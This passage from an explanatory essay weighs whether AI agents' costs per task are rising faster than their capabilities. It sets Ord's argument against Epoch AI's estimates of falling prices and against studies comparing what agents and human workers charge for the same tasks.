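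Half of those attempts fail. If the buyer then has to hire an engineer for $180, the expected cost is $525 + 0.5 × $180 = $615, more than three times the cost of hiring the engineer first. Ord suspected that the prices of OpenAI's models were several times too high, because METR had only estimated them. If o3's price were a third as high, the expected cost would still be about $265.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded from this that METR's trend partly results from rising spending, and that practical use will lag further and further behind it. The evidence is weak because it comes from a handful of models on one chart, with no calculated correlation.

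Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that every model in Ord's analysis had been state of the art when it came out. Once a model can do a task, cheaper models that can do it soon follow, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. A job that costs $50,000 might cost $5,000 a year later. The decline could slow, and benchmarks may overstate it because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle.

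*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports both trends in the same data. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the price of running the best available models rose by a factor of 3 to 18. On a test of graduate-level science questions, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending. The benchmarks were fixed sets of questions rather than increasingly long tasks, so they can't settle whether the cost per human hour is rising at the frontier.

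So Ord is describing what the newest task an agent can manage costs now, while Epoch AI is describing what the same task costs a year later, and they disagree mainly about how long buyers must wait. At Epoch AI's rate, o3's $350 would fall to the engineer's $120 in about six to eight months, and a task that starts at ten times the human cost would match it in 12 to 17 months. For the lag to keep growing as Ord expects, each new generation of agents would have to start further above the human price than the last, and even a tenfold increase in that gap would add only 12 to 17 months.

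They also differ over which tasks to count. Epoch AI credits Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, with the point that even the initial price should be compared with what people would cost. Agents were already far cheaper than people on ordinary work in 2025. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. These averages include tasks the agents failed and exclude the cost of checking the work.

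Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that, with few exceptions, an agent either does a task for less than a person would charge or can't do it at all. GPT-5's curve fits this reasonably well, since the price of an attempt rose 25-fold between 45 minutes and two hours. If that is typical, Ord's expensive region is narrow, and a sensible buyer would switch to a person before reaching it.

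This would also keep spending on agents low relative to their value. A buyer should stop adding spending when another dollar brings only a dollar of value. At that point, the ratio of spending to value equals the percentage rise in value divided by the percentage rise in spending that produced it. If 10% more spending adds only 1% more value, the buyer should be paying about $100 for $1,000 worth of work. Cunningham therefore warns against judging agents' contribution by how much companies spend on them.

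Longer tasks don't necessarily take more tokens per human hour, as long as they are well within an agent's reach. With AISI's exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, tokens per human hour stay level or fall as tasks get longer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found an exponent of 0.64 for GPT-5.4 on mathematical programming puzzles. Both results leave out failures, though. AISI used whichever agent's success took the fewest tokens, and the puzzle study used only problems that the model solved at least half the time. In contrast, *Think Fast* (2026) found that tasks taking humans ten times as long used about 15 times as many reasoning tokens.

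In results from 2026, the cost of AI agents relative to people varied widely by task. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree for $251, about 2% of what an engineer would cost at $150 an hour for two weeks, which is Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the time an engineer would need. On NanoGPT, METR spent up to $10,000 on Opus 4.8 for a gain that people would be expected to deliver for about $3,750.
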